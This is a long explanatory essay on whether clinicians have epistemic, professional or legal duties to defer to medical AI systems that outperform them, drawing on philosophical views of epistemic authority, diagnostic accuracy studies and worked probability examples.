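# Whether clinicians have a duty to follow AI systems that are more accurate than they are

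## What it would mean for a clinician to have a duty to follow AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, estimate patients' risks and propose diagnoses, and on some of these tasks they make fewer mistakes than the clinicians who use them. Some philosophers conclude that a clinician who knows this has a duty, other things being equal, to match their diagnosis to the system's. Others treat the system's output as one piece of evidence among several, or deny that a machine can have this kind of authority in medicine.

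*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a simple case in which a physician judges a patient's CT scan normal and an AI system detects an abnormality. Suppose the scan is of the head, the suspected abnormality is a bleed, and the physician looks again and still sees no bleed.

Disagreements like this do happen, and either the AI or the clinician can be right. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) describes an AI that found a bleed on a brain CT that a radiologist had wrongly reported as normal. The same AI missed 11 other bleeds and raised 46 false alarms. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (2025), an AI checked 1,534 heart scans for pulmonary emboli (blood clots in the arteries of the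 lungs). It flagged 15 scans on which the original radiologist had reported no clot. A second reading found a clot on ten of them and none on the other five.

### Belief, profession and law

Should the physician follow the AI? That depends on which "should" the questioner has in mind.

An epistemic duty concerns what one ought to believe, given one's evidence. The physician's evidence includes their own reading of the scan, the AI's flag, and whatever they know about how often each is right. Whether they ought to believe that there is a bleed depends only on that evidence, not on who might sue or what the patient would prefer.

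A clinician's professional duties come with the role and are set by medical ethics and professional bodies. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review AI outputs, and to keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. This rule settles who decides but not what the physician should think, so a physician could keep final authority and still adopt the AI's diagnosis every time. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, comes closer to a rule about how physicians should think. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the College wants physicians to exercise independent clinical judgement and not defer entirely to an AI output.

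On the legal question, Berz (2026) asks in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* whether a physician breaches the duty of care under English law by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician. A wrong choice is negligent only if it is unreasonable. The law judges reasonableness against the standard of care, which is the level of conduct it requires of a reasonably competent clinician.

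Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with mock jurors that used almost exactly the case of the head scan. Each of the 282 jurors was given one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. In both, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. The jurors must therefore have been responding to how the radiologist reached the conclusion.

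These duties do not always coincide. Suppose the hospital runs a bleed detector that no regulator has approved, and the physician has good grounds for thinking it reliable. They may be rationally bound to believe its output, but Berz points out that using an unapproved device can itself be strong evidence of negligence. Or suppose the physician dismisses a flag out of irritation and there turns out to be no bleed. They have formed a belief badly but harmed nobody, and a negligence claim requires harm caused by the breach.

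### What "prima facie" adds

The best-known statement of the duty comes from Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*. They argue that once AI systems surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have "a prima facie epistemic and professional obligation" to align their verdicts with the system's. This covers two duties, one epistemic and one professional. The claim is conditional because Bjerring and Busch assume a superior system and ask what would follow.

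A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch creates such a duty, but the need to help someone in a road accident on the way overrides it. The duty was still real, and whoever breaks the promise owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a clinician with a prima facie duty to follow an AI may depart from its verdict if they have a reason, but merely disagreeing with the verdict may not be reason enough.

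Bjerring and Busch offer two possible reasons for a physician not to follow an AI system, without committing themselves to either. Medical judgement may contain practical know-how that nobody can encode in an AI system, and patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis. A physician's know-how bears on belief, because it may be a reason to think that the AI has got this patient wrong. A patient's refusal does not change how likely the AI's diagnosis is to be correct. It can release the physician from acting on the diagnosis, but it is hard to see how it could release them from believing it.

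Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a user should not defer to an AI system when forming a belief if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. How often these conditions hold in real clinics is an empirical question. If at least one held in almost every ordinary consultation, a duty to follow AI would have little practical effect.

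### Verdicts and decisions, using and following

The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe concerns verdicts rather than decisions. A verdict is a judgement of fact about a patient, such as a diagnosis or an estimate of risk, while a decision is a choice about what to do.

Pozzi and colleagues describe a case in which a physician and a hypothetical AI system differ over treatment but not diagnosis. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners are the usual treatment, but they carry a serious risk for this patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The AI system recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears them. The disagreement is over how to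 weigh the danger of a clot against that of a bleed, and clinical guidelines do not settle it. Pozzi and colleagues observe that accuracy is a suitable measure for diagnoses but much less so for treatment recommendations.

One could therefore accept that a physician ought to adopt an AI's verdict but deny that this alone implies anything about treatment. Some of the dispute in the literature seems to come from conflating verdicts with treatment decisions. Bjerring and Busch write mostly about verdicts, though they also refer to "recommendations", whereas Pozzi and colleagues define a disagreement as a difference between the AI's output and the clinician's preferred course of action.

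A duty to use an AI requires a clinician to run it and look at its output, while a duty to follow it requires the clinician to accept that output. Berz treats these as separate legal questions and argues that statistical superiority alone creates neither duty.

Much of what a duty to use AI would require is outside an individual clinician's control. Britain's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting an AI system and regards 20 of them as legally necessary, and no radiologist could complete those during a shift. The World Medical Association opposes making the use of AI a condition of a physician's licence or payment. A duty to use AI also does not necessarily include a duty to follow it, since physicians must often order a test whose result they then weigh against everything else. The epistemic duty differs because once the flag is on the screen, it is part of the physician's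 evidence, whether or not anyone had a duty to put it there.

### What "more accurate" means

The argument for following an AI starts from its greater accuracy, which can be measured in several ways. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) compared an AI with routine radiology reports on 495 brain scans, 197 of which showed a bleed by the study's reference standard.

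| | AI | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, out of 197 | 189 | 181 |
| False alarms, out of 298 scans without a bleed | 46 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Specificity | 84.6% | 96.3% |
| Scans classified correctly, out of 495 | 441 (89.1%) | 468 (94.5%) |

The AI missed half as many bleeds, 8 against 16, but it raised about four times as many false alarms and classified fewer scans correctly overall. Whether it was more accurate depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, which can't be made from the table alone. If missing a bleed is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look, the AI did better.

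A physician looking at a flag wants to know how often flags are right. In this study, where two in five patients had a bleed, 189 of the AI's 235 flags (80%) were right. If only 50 of 1,000 emergency patients had a bleed, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the AI would find about 48 of the bleeds and wrongly flag about 147 of the other 950 patients, so only about one flag in four would be right. The physician in the example has also read the scan as normal, which should ordinarily make a bleed even less likely.

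Calibration also matters for systems that give a probability instead of a flag. A system is well calibrated if, of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition. A system that reported double each patient's true risk, 10% instead of 5% and 40% instead of 20%, would still rank patients correctly, and if its alarm threshold were doubled too, its sensitivity and specificity would not change. But a clinician who relied on its probabilities would think each patient's risk was twice what it really was.

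A claim that an AI is "more accurate" must also specify the task, the population and the comparison group. A bleed detector only looks for bleeding, while the radiologist who reads the same scan must also report tumours and fractures. Populations differ too. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. When a majority of the study's radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right 76 of the 86 times.

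An AI's advantage over clinicians depends on which clinicians it is compared with and what information they have. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), AI systems flagged 24 brain bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, but a second radiologist caught 16 of them. An AI that improves on one reader may therefore add much less to a department where two people read every scan. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal disease in which an AI had an error rate of 5.5% and the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. They add that the gap between AI and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could see patients' histories and notes.

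In some studies that compare clinicians with AI, the clinicians can see the AI's output, so the results don't show how accurate they would be alone. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), for example, radiologists with this help were right on 99.5% of scans and the AI services on 90.1%. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) reports radiologists' errors with and without the AI. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made 7.

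### Kinds of medical AI

The bleed detector is an image classifier, which takes a scan and returns a label, sometimes with the suspicious area marked. Risk predictors take measurements and records and return a probability, such as a patient's chance of developing a disease within a given number of years. Many systems of both kinds are opaque, meaning that clinicians can see the outputs but nobody can explain why the system produced them.

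Language models take text, such as a case history with a question, and return text, such as a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. When Bjerring and Busch wrote, text-processing systems were used mainly to mine records and medical literature and less often for diagnosis, but that has changed. Berz, whose analysis leaves generative AI aside, mentions a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. A clinician can at least examine the reasons a language model gives, though these may not be what produced the answer. Accuracy is also harder to define for language models, because sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no questions, not to lists of possible diagnoses.

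Any of these systems may advise a clinician or act without one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a clinician interpreting the images. Pozzi and colleagues regard such standalone uses as exceptions. The World Medical Association accepts such uses for specific, well-defined tasks, under human accountability. When an AI acts alone, there is no clinician's verdict for it to replace, so the duty to follow mainly concerns AI that advises clinicians.

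### Who holds what

Bjerring and Busch defend the prima facie duty, although their main aim is to show that honouring it would conflict with patient-centred medicine. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens hold the milder view that a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm can reasonably defer to it, which means adopting its verdict because of its source and not because one has checked the reasons. Those who think that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, sources much better placed than their users to reach the truth in some domain, disagree about what this demands. Preemption, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, is the view that the authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Lange rejects preemption for AI in favour of a total evidence view, on which the verdict is strong evidence to weigh together with those reasons, and extends that view to chatbots in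 *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel would send any diagnostic disagreement to a second physician. Professional bodies mostly insist that clinicians be free to overrule the AI, but say little about when they should. Some critics deny that AI can be a medical authority. *Relational ethics and structural epistemic injustice of AI* challenges the supposed obligation on the ground that AI-based decision support risks excluding patients and staff from the making of medical knowledge. Pozzi and colleagues want no standard rule, because a clinician and an AI may disagree for too many different reasons, and both may be wrong.

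## The case for following the more accurate source

Bjerring and Busch spend only a few paragraphs defending the duty to follow AI. They need it only as a premise, and they describe it as a "working assumption". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If a practitioner knows of a source that is more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than they are, then, everything being equal, they should treat it as an expert and align their verdicts with it.
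2. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will be more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than even the best practitioners.
3. Practitioners in those areas will know this.
4. So practitioners in those areas should, everything being equal, align their verdicts with the AI's.

Bjerring and Busch do not list the third premise separately, but the first cannot be applied without it. A doctor who does not know how accurate a system is does not "know of" a better source, even if the system is one.

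### From general practitioner to specialist to AI

The first premise is a claim about what people ought to do, supported by an analogy with human experts. Suppose a general practitioner is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan. Bjerring and Busch argue that the practitioner should adopt the opinion an MRI specialist would form from the scan, partly because the specialist knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and makes better predictions from the image. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, then the specialist has the same reasons to adopt the AI's opinion.

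The analogy is weaker than it looks because the general practitioner is unsure, whereas the physician in the head-scan case has looked twice and still sees no bleed. Someone without a firm view gives up little by adopting someone else's. Bjerring and Busch could reply that feeling sure does not make the physician more accurate than the AI. That is true on average, but physicians may feel surest in the cases they get right.

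Specialists are also better than general practitioners at explaining a diagnosis and answering questions about it, and an opaque AI system can't do either. Bjerring and Busch leave explanation out of their comparison and count its loss as a separate drawback of following AI. So the AI takes over the specialist's role only as a source of accurate answers.

### What Bjerring and Busch stipulate

Bjerring and Busch stipulate the second premise, though they cite evidence that it may come true. In one study, software distinguished recurrent brain tumours from radiation damage correctly in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists were correct in 7 and 8. The sample is very small, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that results in machine learning are hard to reproduce, that the field has no standard measures of performance, and that nobody requires developers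 to publish the situations in which their systems fail. They then set these "childhood diseases" aside and consider only systems that they assume outperform practitioners.

The assumption about knowledge probably matters more than the one about accuracy. A reviewer of Bjerring and Busch's paper suggested that the strength of the duty might depend on how much the clinician knows. A junior doctor with little information would then have a stronger obligation than an experienced colleague to take the AI's output at face value. Bjerring and Busch find this interesting but set it aside because they assume the AI has more information than even the experts.

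That assumption removes a clinician's most obvious reason for dissenting, which is that the system missed a fact. If the system has all the information the clinician has, the clinician can only claim to have interpreted it better. But the bleed detector receives a scan, while the physician may also have examined the patient and heard how the injury happened. A system can therefore be more accurate than a clinician despite having less information about the patient, and the argument as Bjerring and Busch state it does not cover such a system.

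The phrase "everything being equal" makes the duty easier to defend but harder to apply. A single case in which a clinician rightly departs from the AI would not refute it, because Bjerring and Busch can answer that something in that case was not equal. They accept that epistemic and non-epistemic considerations could override the duty, but the only ones they specify are medical know-how and a patient's right to withdraw. A clinician deciding whether to follow an AI's flag would need to know what the others are.

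### Grote and Berens's more cautious version

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) begin with a case less favourable to the AI. A clinician examines a patient's skin and concludes, with a confidence of 0.8, that the patient has a certain disease, but an algorithm gives a different diagnosis with similar confidence. Grote and Berens treat the clinician and the algorithm as peers, meaning they are equally competent at the task, although they learned it in different ways.

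Philosophers disagree about how to respond when a peer disagrees. Some hold the equal weight view, that the disagreement should lower one's confidence, while others hold the steadfast view, that one may keep one's own judgement. Grote and Berens take the first view to favour deferring to the algorithm and the second to favour keeping one's own diagnosis, and they conclude that the clinician faces a stalemate. But the equal weight view does not seem to favour deferring. If two equally good judges give different diagnoses with equal confidence, weighting them equally leaves the clinician undecided, with no reason to prefer the algorithm's answer.

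Grote and Berens point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that people's reports of their own confidence often differ from probabilities. A confidence score of 0.8 may therefore mean one thing from the clinician and another from the algorithm, so the clinician cannot settle which diagnosis to follow by comparing scores, as they could if both were well calibrated. The clinician also cannot ask the algorithm for its reasons. Grote and Berens think that, in practice, this leaves the clinician to choose between their own diagnosis and the algorithm's.

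Grote and Berens note that deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable, especially for a novice, because it has probably learned from the diagnoses of several expert clinicians. But they also adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's principle that someone may accept another's word on trust if they recognise that the other is well placed to know, and better placed than they are, and if they are aware of no contrary evidence. They doubt that a clinician can establish this about an opaque and overconfident algorithm, and conclude that deferring is tempting but lacks proper support.

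Grote and Berens therefore treat deference as at most reasonable, not as the duty Bjerring and Busch take it to be. They also question the third premise, that practitioners will know the AI is superior. Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) cites both papers for the claim that doctors will have an epistemic obligation to defer to AI that surpasses them. Bjerring and Busch do make this claim, but Grote and Berens defend a weaker one.

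Opacity need not stop clinicians from knowing that a system is superior. Bjerring and Busch think that a practitioner who knows a new blood test is more reliable than the old ones, but has no idea how it works, is clearly obliged to rely on it. Likewise, a hospital can find out how often a bleed detector is right by comparing its flags with patients' eventual diagnoses, without being able to explain any of the flags. Grote and Berens's doubt is more convincing about a confidence score for one patient than about an error rate measured over thousands.

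### Clinical and statistical prediction

The idea that clinicians should defer to a more accurate procedure is older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method a professional uses judgement, while in the statistical method someone applies a fixed formula or table. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the professionals or better.

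Later reviews found much the same. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

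Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows that the professor has just broken a leg. That person should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

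This research makes the second premise more believable, because procedures far cruder than today's AI have long matched or beaten trained professionals. But it does not establish the premise for any particular AI system. Many of the studies concerned forecasts of behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, rather than the reading of scans. Anyone could also inspect the formulas, so a clinician could see that they did not include broken legs. It is much harder to know what information an opaque system has already used.

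Physicians and AI systems sometimes differ in their strengths rather than in their overall accuracy. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients* found this when it compared physicians with a system that predicts complications after a kidney transplant. The paper raises the possibility that, as such systems improve, the burden of proof will shift to physicians who depart from them. But it expects practice to be more fragmented, partly because a false alarm about kidney failure does a different kind of harm from a missed case.

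### The track-record argument

Bjerring and Busch say that practitioners should align their verdicts with the AI's, but say little about what practitioners should do with their own reasons. Preemption is the strictest answer to that question. It derives from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, the kind that tells people what to do. In Raz's example, two people in a dispute give their arguments to an arbitrator, who decides on the basis of them. If either person then weighs the decision against the same arguments and acts on the result, there was no point in going to arbitration.

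According to Raz, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will act on your own reasons better by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Zagzebski (2014) applies this to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. On her account, another person's belief has authority for you if you judge conscientiously that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself. Their belief then replaces your other reasons on the question. In her second version, the test is whether the resulting belief is more likely to survive your own careful reflection.

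This argument can apply to an AI system even if the system has no beliefs. A review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* notes that she allows an object, or even a strategy, to be an epistemic authority. Part of her case for trusting other people rests on their similarity to oneself, and that part applies less easily to AI. But her first test depends only on who is more likely to be right, and she argues that even an epistemic egoist should accept it. She describes the standard egoist as someone who asks other people to prove themselves before relying on their beliefs. A well-tested AI system has a better claim to meeting this standard than most human advisers, whose error rates are rarely measured.

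On this test, a source can also be an authority for one person but not for another. An AI system that is right nine times in ten could be an authority for a doctor who is right eight times in ten, but not for a colleague who is right more often than the AI.

Zagzebski's test only compares believing the authority with working things out alone, but a clinician can also work things out with the AI's verdict as one consideration. The track-record argument is meant to rule this out. Lange presents it as follows. If an authority reliably outperforms you, any "half-measure", such as balancing its output against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate. Either you arrive at the authority's verdict anyway, and the weighing made no difference, or you reach a different verdict and have left the more reliable source for a less reliable one. Lange goes on to reject preemption for AI, but the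 argument is strong enough to need an answer.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 patients have a certain disease, and the AI is right about 900 of them and the doctor about 800. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is right.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
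| AI wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

There are only two possible verdicts, so when the doctor and the AI disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong. They disagree on 260 patients. The AI is right in 180 of these cases and the doctor in 80.

A doctor who always follows the AI gets 900 patients right. Suppose the doctor instead overrules it in 104 of the 260 disagreements, or 40%, and chooses which to overrule no better than at random. On average, the doctor will reverse 72 of the AI's 180 correct verdicts and fix 32 of its 80 mistakes. That is a net loss of 40, which leaves 860 correct, more than the 800 the doctor would get right alone but fewer than by following the AI. A doctor who overrules the AI in every disagreement gets only 800 right.

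The AI's and the doctor's errors are probably not independent, since a faint bleed is hard for everybody to see, but the main result does not depend on independence. Let *b* be the number of patients whom both get right. The AI alone is then right about 900 − *b* patients and the doctor alone about 800 − *b*, so the difference is always 100. If the doctor is never right when the AI is wrong, they disagree about 100 patients and the AI is right about all of them. If their errors never coincide, they disagree about 300 patients and the AI is right about 200. In every case, overruling the AI in a random 40% of disagreements loses 40 correct verdicts on average.

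A more accurate AI must therefore disagree with the doctor fairly often (for at least 100 patients in this example). Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, suggest that this may help explain why physicians use good algorithms unevenly, since physicians do not know what to do with information that conflicts with what they already believe. Hatherley argues that one of the main reasons for developing medical AI is to reduce human error, and that it can't do that unless clinicians usually give a highly reliable system's output more weight than their own intuitions.

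The figures of 900 and 800 are invented, but the assumption that the doctor overrules at random is an empirical claim about doctors and could easily be false. Suppose the doctor overrules the AI for only 60 patients, chosen because something about them seemed wrong, and is right about 40 of them. The doctor corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 20, so the total rises from 900 to 920. A doctor who overruled the AI in exactly the 80 cases where it was wrong and they were right would reach 980.

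To do better than the AI, then, the doctor must be right in more than half of the cases in which they overrule it. This is difficult, because across all disagreements in this example the doctor is right at most a third of the time. But the doctor can still meet this standard, and the track-record argument does not show otherwise, because it compares only the average reliability of the two sources. A doctor who weighs the AI's verdict against other evidence overrules it only in selected cases, so the relevant comparison is how reliable each of them is in those cases.

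### From belief to professional duty

Even if the track-record argument succeeds, it shows only what a clinician should believe, and some philosophers hesitate to call this a duty. Zagzebski writes about what a rational person "should" do and avoids the language of duty, though she does not object to Arnon Keren's stronger claim that an epistemic authority can give others a duty to believe. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks whether anyone has a duty to believe something because an expert has said so, and what duties towards experts would remain if preemption were false.

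Another argument for a duty is that clinicians must act in their patients' interests, which seems to require relying on the best available information about what is wrong with them. If the AI's diagnosis is the best available information, clinicians should rely on it. A walker who ignores a good weather forecast gets wet, which is mostly the walker's own business, but when a clinician ignores a better diagnosis, the patient suffers. In the worked example, the doctor who overrules the AI at random leaves 40 more patients with a wrong diagnosis, and it would be hard to justify this to those patients by appealing to the value of independent judgement.

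In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians have a prima facie moral obligation to treat patients on the basis of the most accurate information available, and that it would at least be unethical to prefer a source they know to be inferior. It is hard to see how clinicians who treat an AI as the expert could justify ignoring its output. Overruling an AI that they know to be more accurate than they are would be ethically "perilous".

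This is the researchers' reasoning, and most of the clinicians they interviewed took a different view. They interviewed 30, mainly in Australia and New Zealand: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers (technicians specialising in skin imaging). Twenty-five had some experience with AI tools. The clinicians generally valued their own judgement highly and preferred to use AI as one tool among many, or to check a conclusion they had already reached. One dermatologist reported never acting on the AI's output alone.

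Partridge and colleagues trace this preference to two beliefs. The first is that current tools are not accurate enough to create an obligation to follow them. One general practitioner said that, in their own data, general practitioners were finding melanomas earlier and at a smaller size than the AI was. The second is that clinicians are accountable for their decisions, so deferring to a machine could mean giving up their own responsibility. Only the second conflicts with the duty to follow a superior system, because a clinician who holds the first can accept Bjerring and Busch's whole argument and still say that no superior system exists yet. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own professional contacts, so the interviews do not show how common either belief is among clinicians.

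Bjerring and Busch's reviewer, like Grote and Berens, suggested that novices have the most reason to defer. The worked example supports this, because a less accurate doctor has more to gain by following the AI. Some of the interviewees had come to think the opposite. They feared that an inexperienced user would not notice when the AI had made a strange mistake, and would never develop the judgement needed to notice. One dermatologist had at first believed that AI would mainly help beginners, but now thought that users had to be quite good already. Both views could be correct, because following the AI may give a novice the best chance of being right about today's patient and still make them a worse clinician in ten years.

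The duty to rely on the best available information may not require clinicians to follow a more accurate AI, because combining its verdict with their own may be more accurate still. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, radiologists working with the AI made far fewer errors than either the AI or the radiologists made alone. That AI was less accurate than the radiologists, so the result does not show what would happen with a more accurate one. But where a combination does better than the AI, the patient's interest requires the clinician to combine the two verdicts, and simply following the AI would breach the duty to rely on the best available information.

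A clinician who seems to overrule an AI's diagnosis may only be making a decision about treatment. Another dermatologist in the study said they would cut out a mole that the AI classified as benign if they still felt it was not. Removing a harmless mole usually does little damage, while leaving a melanoma can be fatal, so a dermatologist could accept that the AI is probably right and still have good reason to operate.

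## The AI's verdict as evidence to be weighed, and what to do when it disagrees

A doctor who overrules a more accurate AI only in well-chosen cases can do better than a doctor who always follows it. Preemption rules out such exceptions because it sets aside even good reasons for making them. Lange's total evidence view allows them, though Lange thinks users should strongly defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage.

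### Three objections to preemption

Philosophers first raised Lange's three objections against preemption for human authorities. Lange argues that each is more serious for AI.

Authorities sometimes miss something that a less expert person knows. Anyone who discards their own reasons in favour of the authority's verdict loses that information. Lange thinks AI encourages this deference because a system with an excellent record and hidden reasoning can seem infallible, so users assume it has already allowed for whatever they know. A physician who has heard how the patient hit their head might suppose the bleed detector took this into account, though it received only the scan.

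Preemptionists need not claim that any authority is infallible, and they can reply that users should learn what information a system receives. They have more trouble explaining why the detector's good average record should make a physician's knowledge worthless when it includes relevant information that the detector lacks.

Preemption can also trap people who trust a bad authority, because they have set aside the reasons that might have exposed it. Lange calls this entrenchment. A human authority often gives warning signs, such as hesitation or self-contradiction, but Lange thinks AI systems lack these "failure markers". Lange also worries about systems that shape what their users see and believe. News feeds seem a more obvious example than bleed detectors, but something similar could happen in a hospital. If radiologists always adopted the detector's verdict, and the hospital then measured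 the detector against the radiologists' reports, the detector would appear to be right every time.

Lange's last objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A doctor who follows a human specialist can partly reconstruct the specialist's reasoning, because the two share a medical education. A doctor who follows an opaque AI gives up their own reasons and gets only a verdict. The doctor loses understanding but not necessarily accuracy, and a patient would probably prefer a correct diagnosis the doctor can't explain to a mistaken one the doctor can. But the doctor may need the grounds later, because without them it is hard to tell whether a new test result undermines the diagnosis.

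### Where Lange and the preemptionist part ways

On Lange's account, the user defers to the system unless the question falls outside its validated domain, it shows signs of unreliability, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or there is evidence that it plausibly did not consider.

This procedure is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because when no condition holds, the physician's own reading of the scan doesn't affect which verdict they adopt. A preemptionist can also accept most of the conditions. A detector that is unreliable, or untested on children, is not an authority on a child's scan, and two authorities that contradict each other cannot both replace the physician's reasons. The procedure differs from preemption mainly in how it treats evidence that the system did not consider, because that evidence concerns the patient and doesn't make the system less reliable in general.

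Lange claims that the total evidence view helps clinicians keep their skills, because they must look out for exceptions, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. Lange also claims that it explains why distrust of a poorly tested system can be rational. The prediction about skills holds only if clinicians look for exceptions and don't just accept the default. Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, provided they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have an organised way to question odd results.

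### How strong must a missing fact be?

In the earlier example, the AI was right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the doctor for 800. They disagreed on 260 patients, and the AI was right for 180 of those. So when the doctor knows only that they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1.

Now suppose the doctor learns a fact that the AI lacked. How much the fact should change the odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more common the fact is in disagreements where the doctor is right than in those where the AI is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds:

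odds that the AI is right = 2.25 ÷ likelihood ratio

The doctor's verdict becomes the more probable one only if the likelihood ratio is greater than 2.25. The table compares two possible facts.

| | Stronger fact | Weaker fact |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the AI is right | 36 of 180 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Present when the doctor is right | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2 |
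| Chance that the doctor is right, given the fact | 48 of 84 (57%) | 32 of 68 (47%) |
| Correct verdicts out of 1,000 if the doctor overrules whenever the fact is present | 912 | 896 |

The weaker fact favours the doctor's verdict, lowering the chance that the AI is right from 69% to 53%. The AI is still more likely to be right, so a doctor who overruled it because of this fact would do slightly worse than one who always followed the AI. A strict preemptionist would ignore the fact. On the total evidence view, the doctor should keep the AI's verdict but be much less sure of it, which may be a good reason to order another test.

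The figure of 2.25 comes from assuming that the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent. If both tend to fail on the same patients, the AI's odds of being right when they disagree are higher. For example, if the doctor were right about only 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes, the AI would be right in 140 disagreements and the doctor in 40. A fact would then need a likelihood ratio above 3.5 to justify overruling the AI.

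When a doctor and an AI disagree, the odds that the AI is right may also depend on which of them reported the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks radiologists' disagreements with a system for detecting pulmonary embolism over the five years after its introduction in 2019. Cases in which radiologists reported a clot that the AI had not detected stayed at 2–3% throughout, while radiologists became much less likely to reject the AI's positive findings. How follow-up scans resolved the disagreements also depended on whether the radiologist or the AI had reported the clot. A doctor who dismisses a flag should therefore use the odds for dismissed flags, if anyone has measured them, rather than an average over all disagreements.

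A doctor can easily count the same evidence twice. The 2.25 already includes the fact that the doctor read the scan and disagreed with the AI. If the doctor in the head-scan case looks again and still sees no bleed, that adds some evidence, but probably not much, because they may well overlook whatever they missed the first time.

### Broken legs

Meehl's professor with a broken leg is an extreme case of a fact missing from a formula. If the formula gives a 95% chance that the professor will go to the cinema, the odds are 19 to 1. To make staying at home more likely, the missing fact would have to be more than 19 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out, as a newly broken leg surely is. Anyone can see without special training that the leg is broken and why it matters, and anyone can check that the formula did not include it.

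A medical equivalent might be a recent injection of contrast dye, which can look like blood on a CT scan. Suppose the physician knows that the patient had one a few hours ago, and the bleed detector receives only the image. The physician can't see how the detector reached its verdict, but knowing its inputs is enough to be sure that it did not use the patient's notes. This is harder with a system that reads the patient's whole record, since it may or may not have allowed for the injection.

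A physician's feeling that the patient "doesn't seem like someone with a bleed" may well carry information, but few physicians know how often such feelings are right when an AI contradicts them, so most can't tell whether its likelihood ratio is 1.2 or 12.

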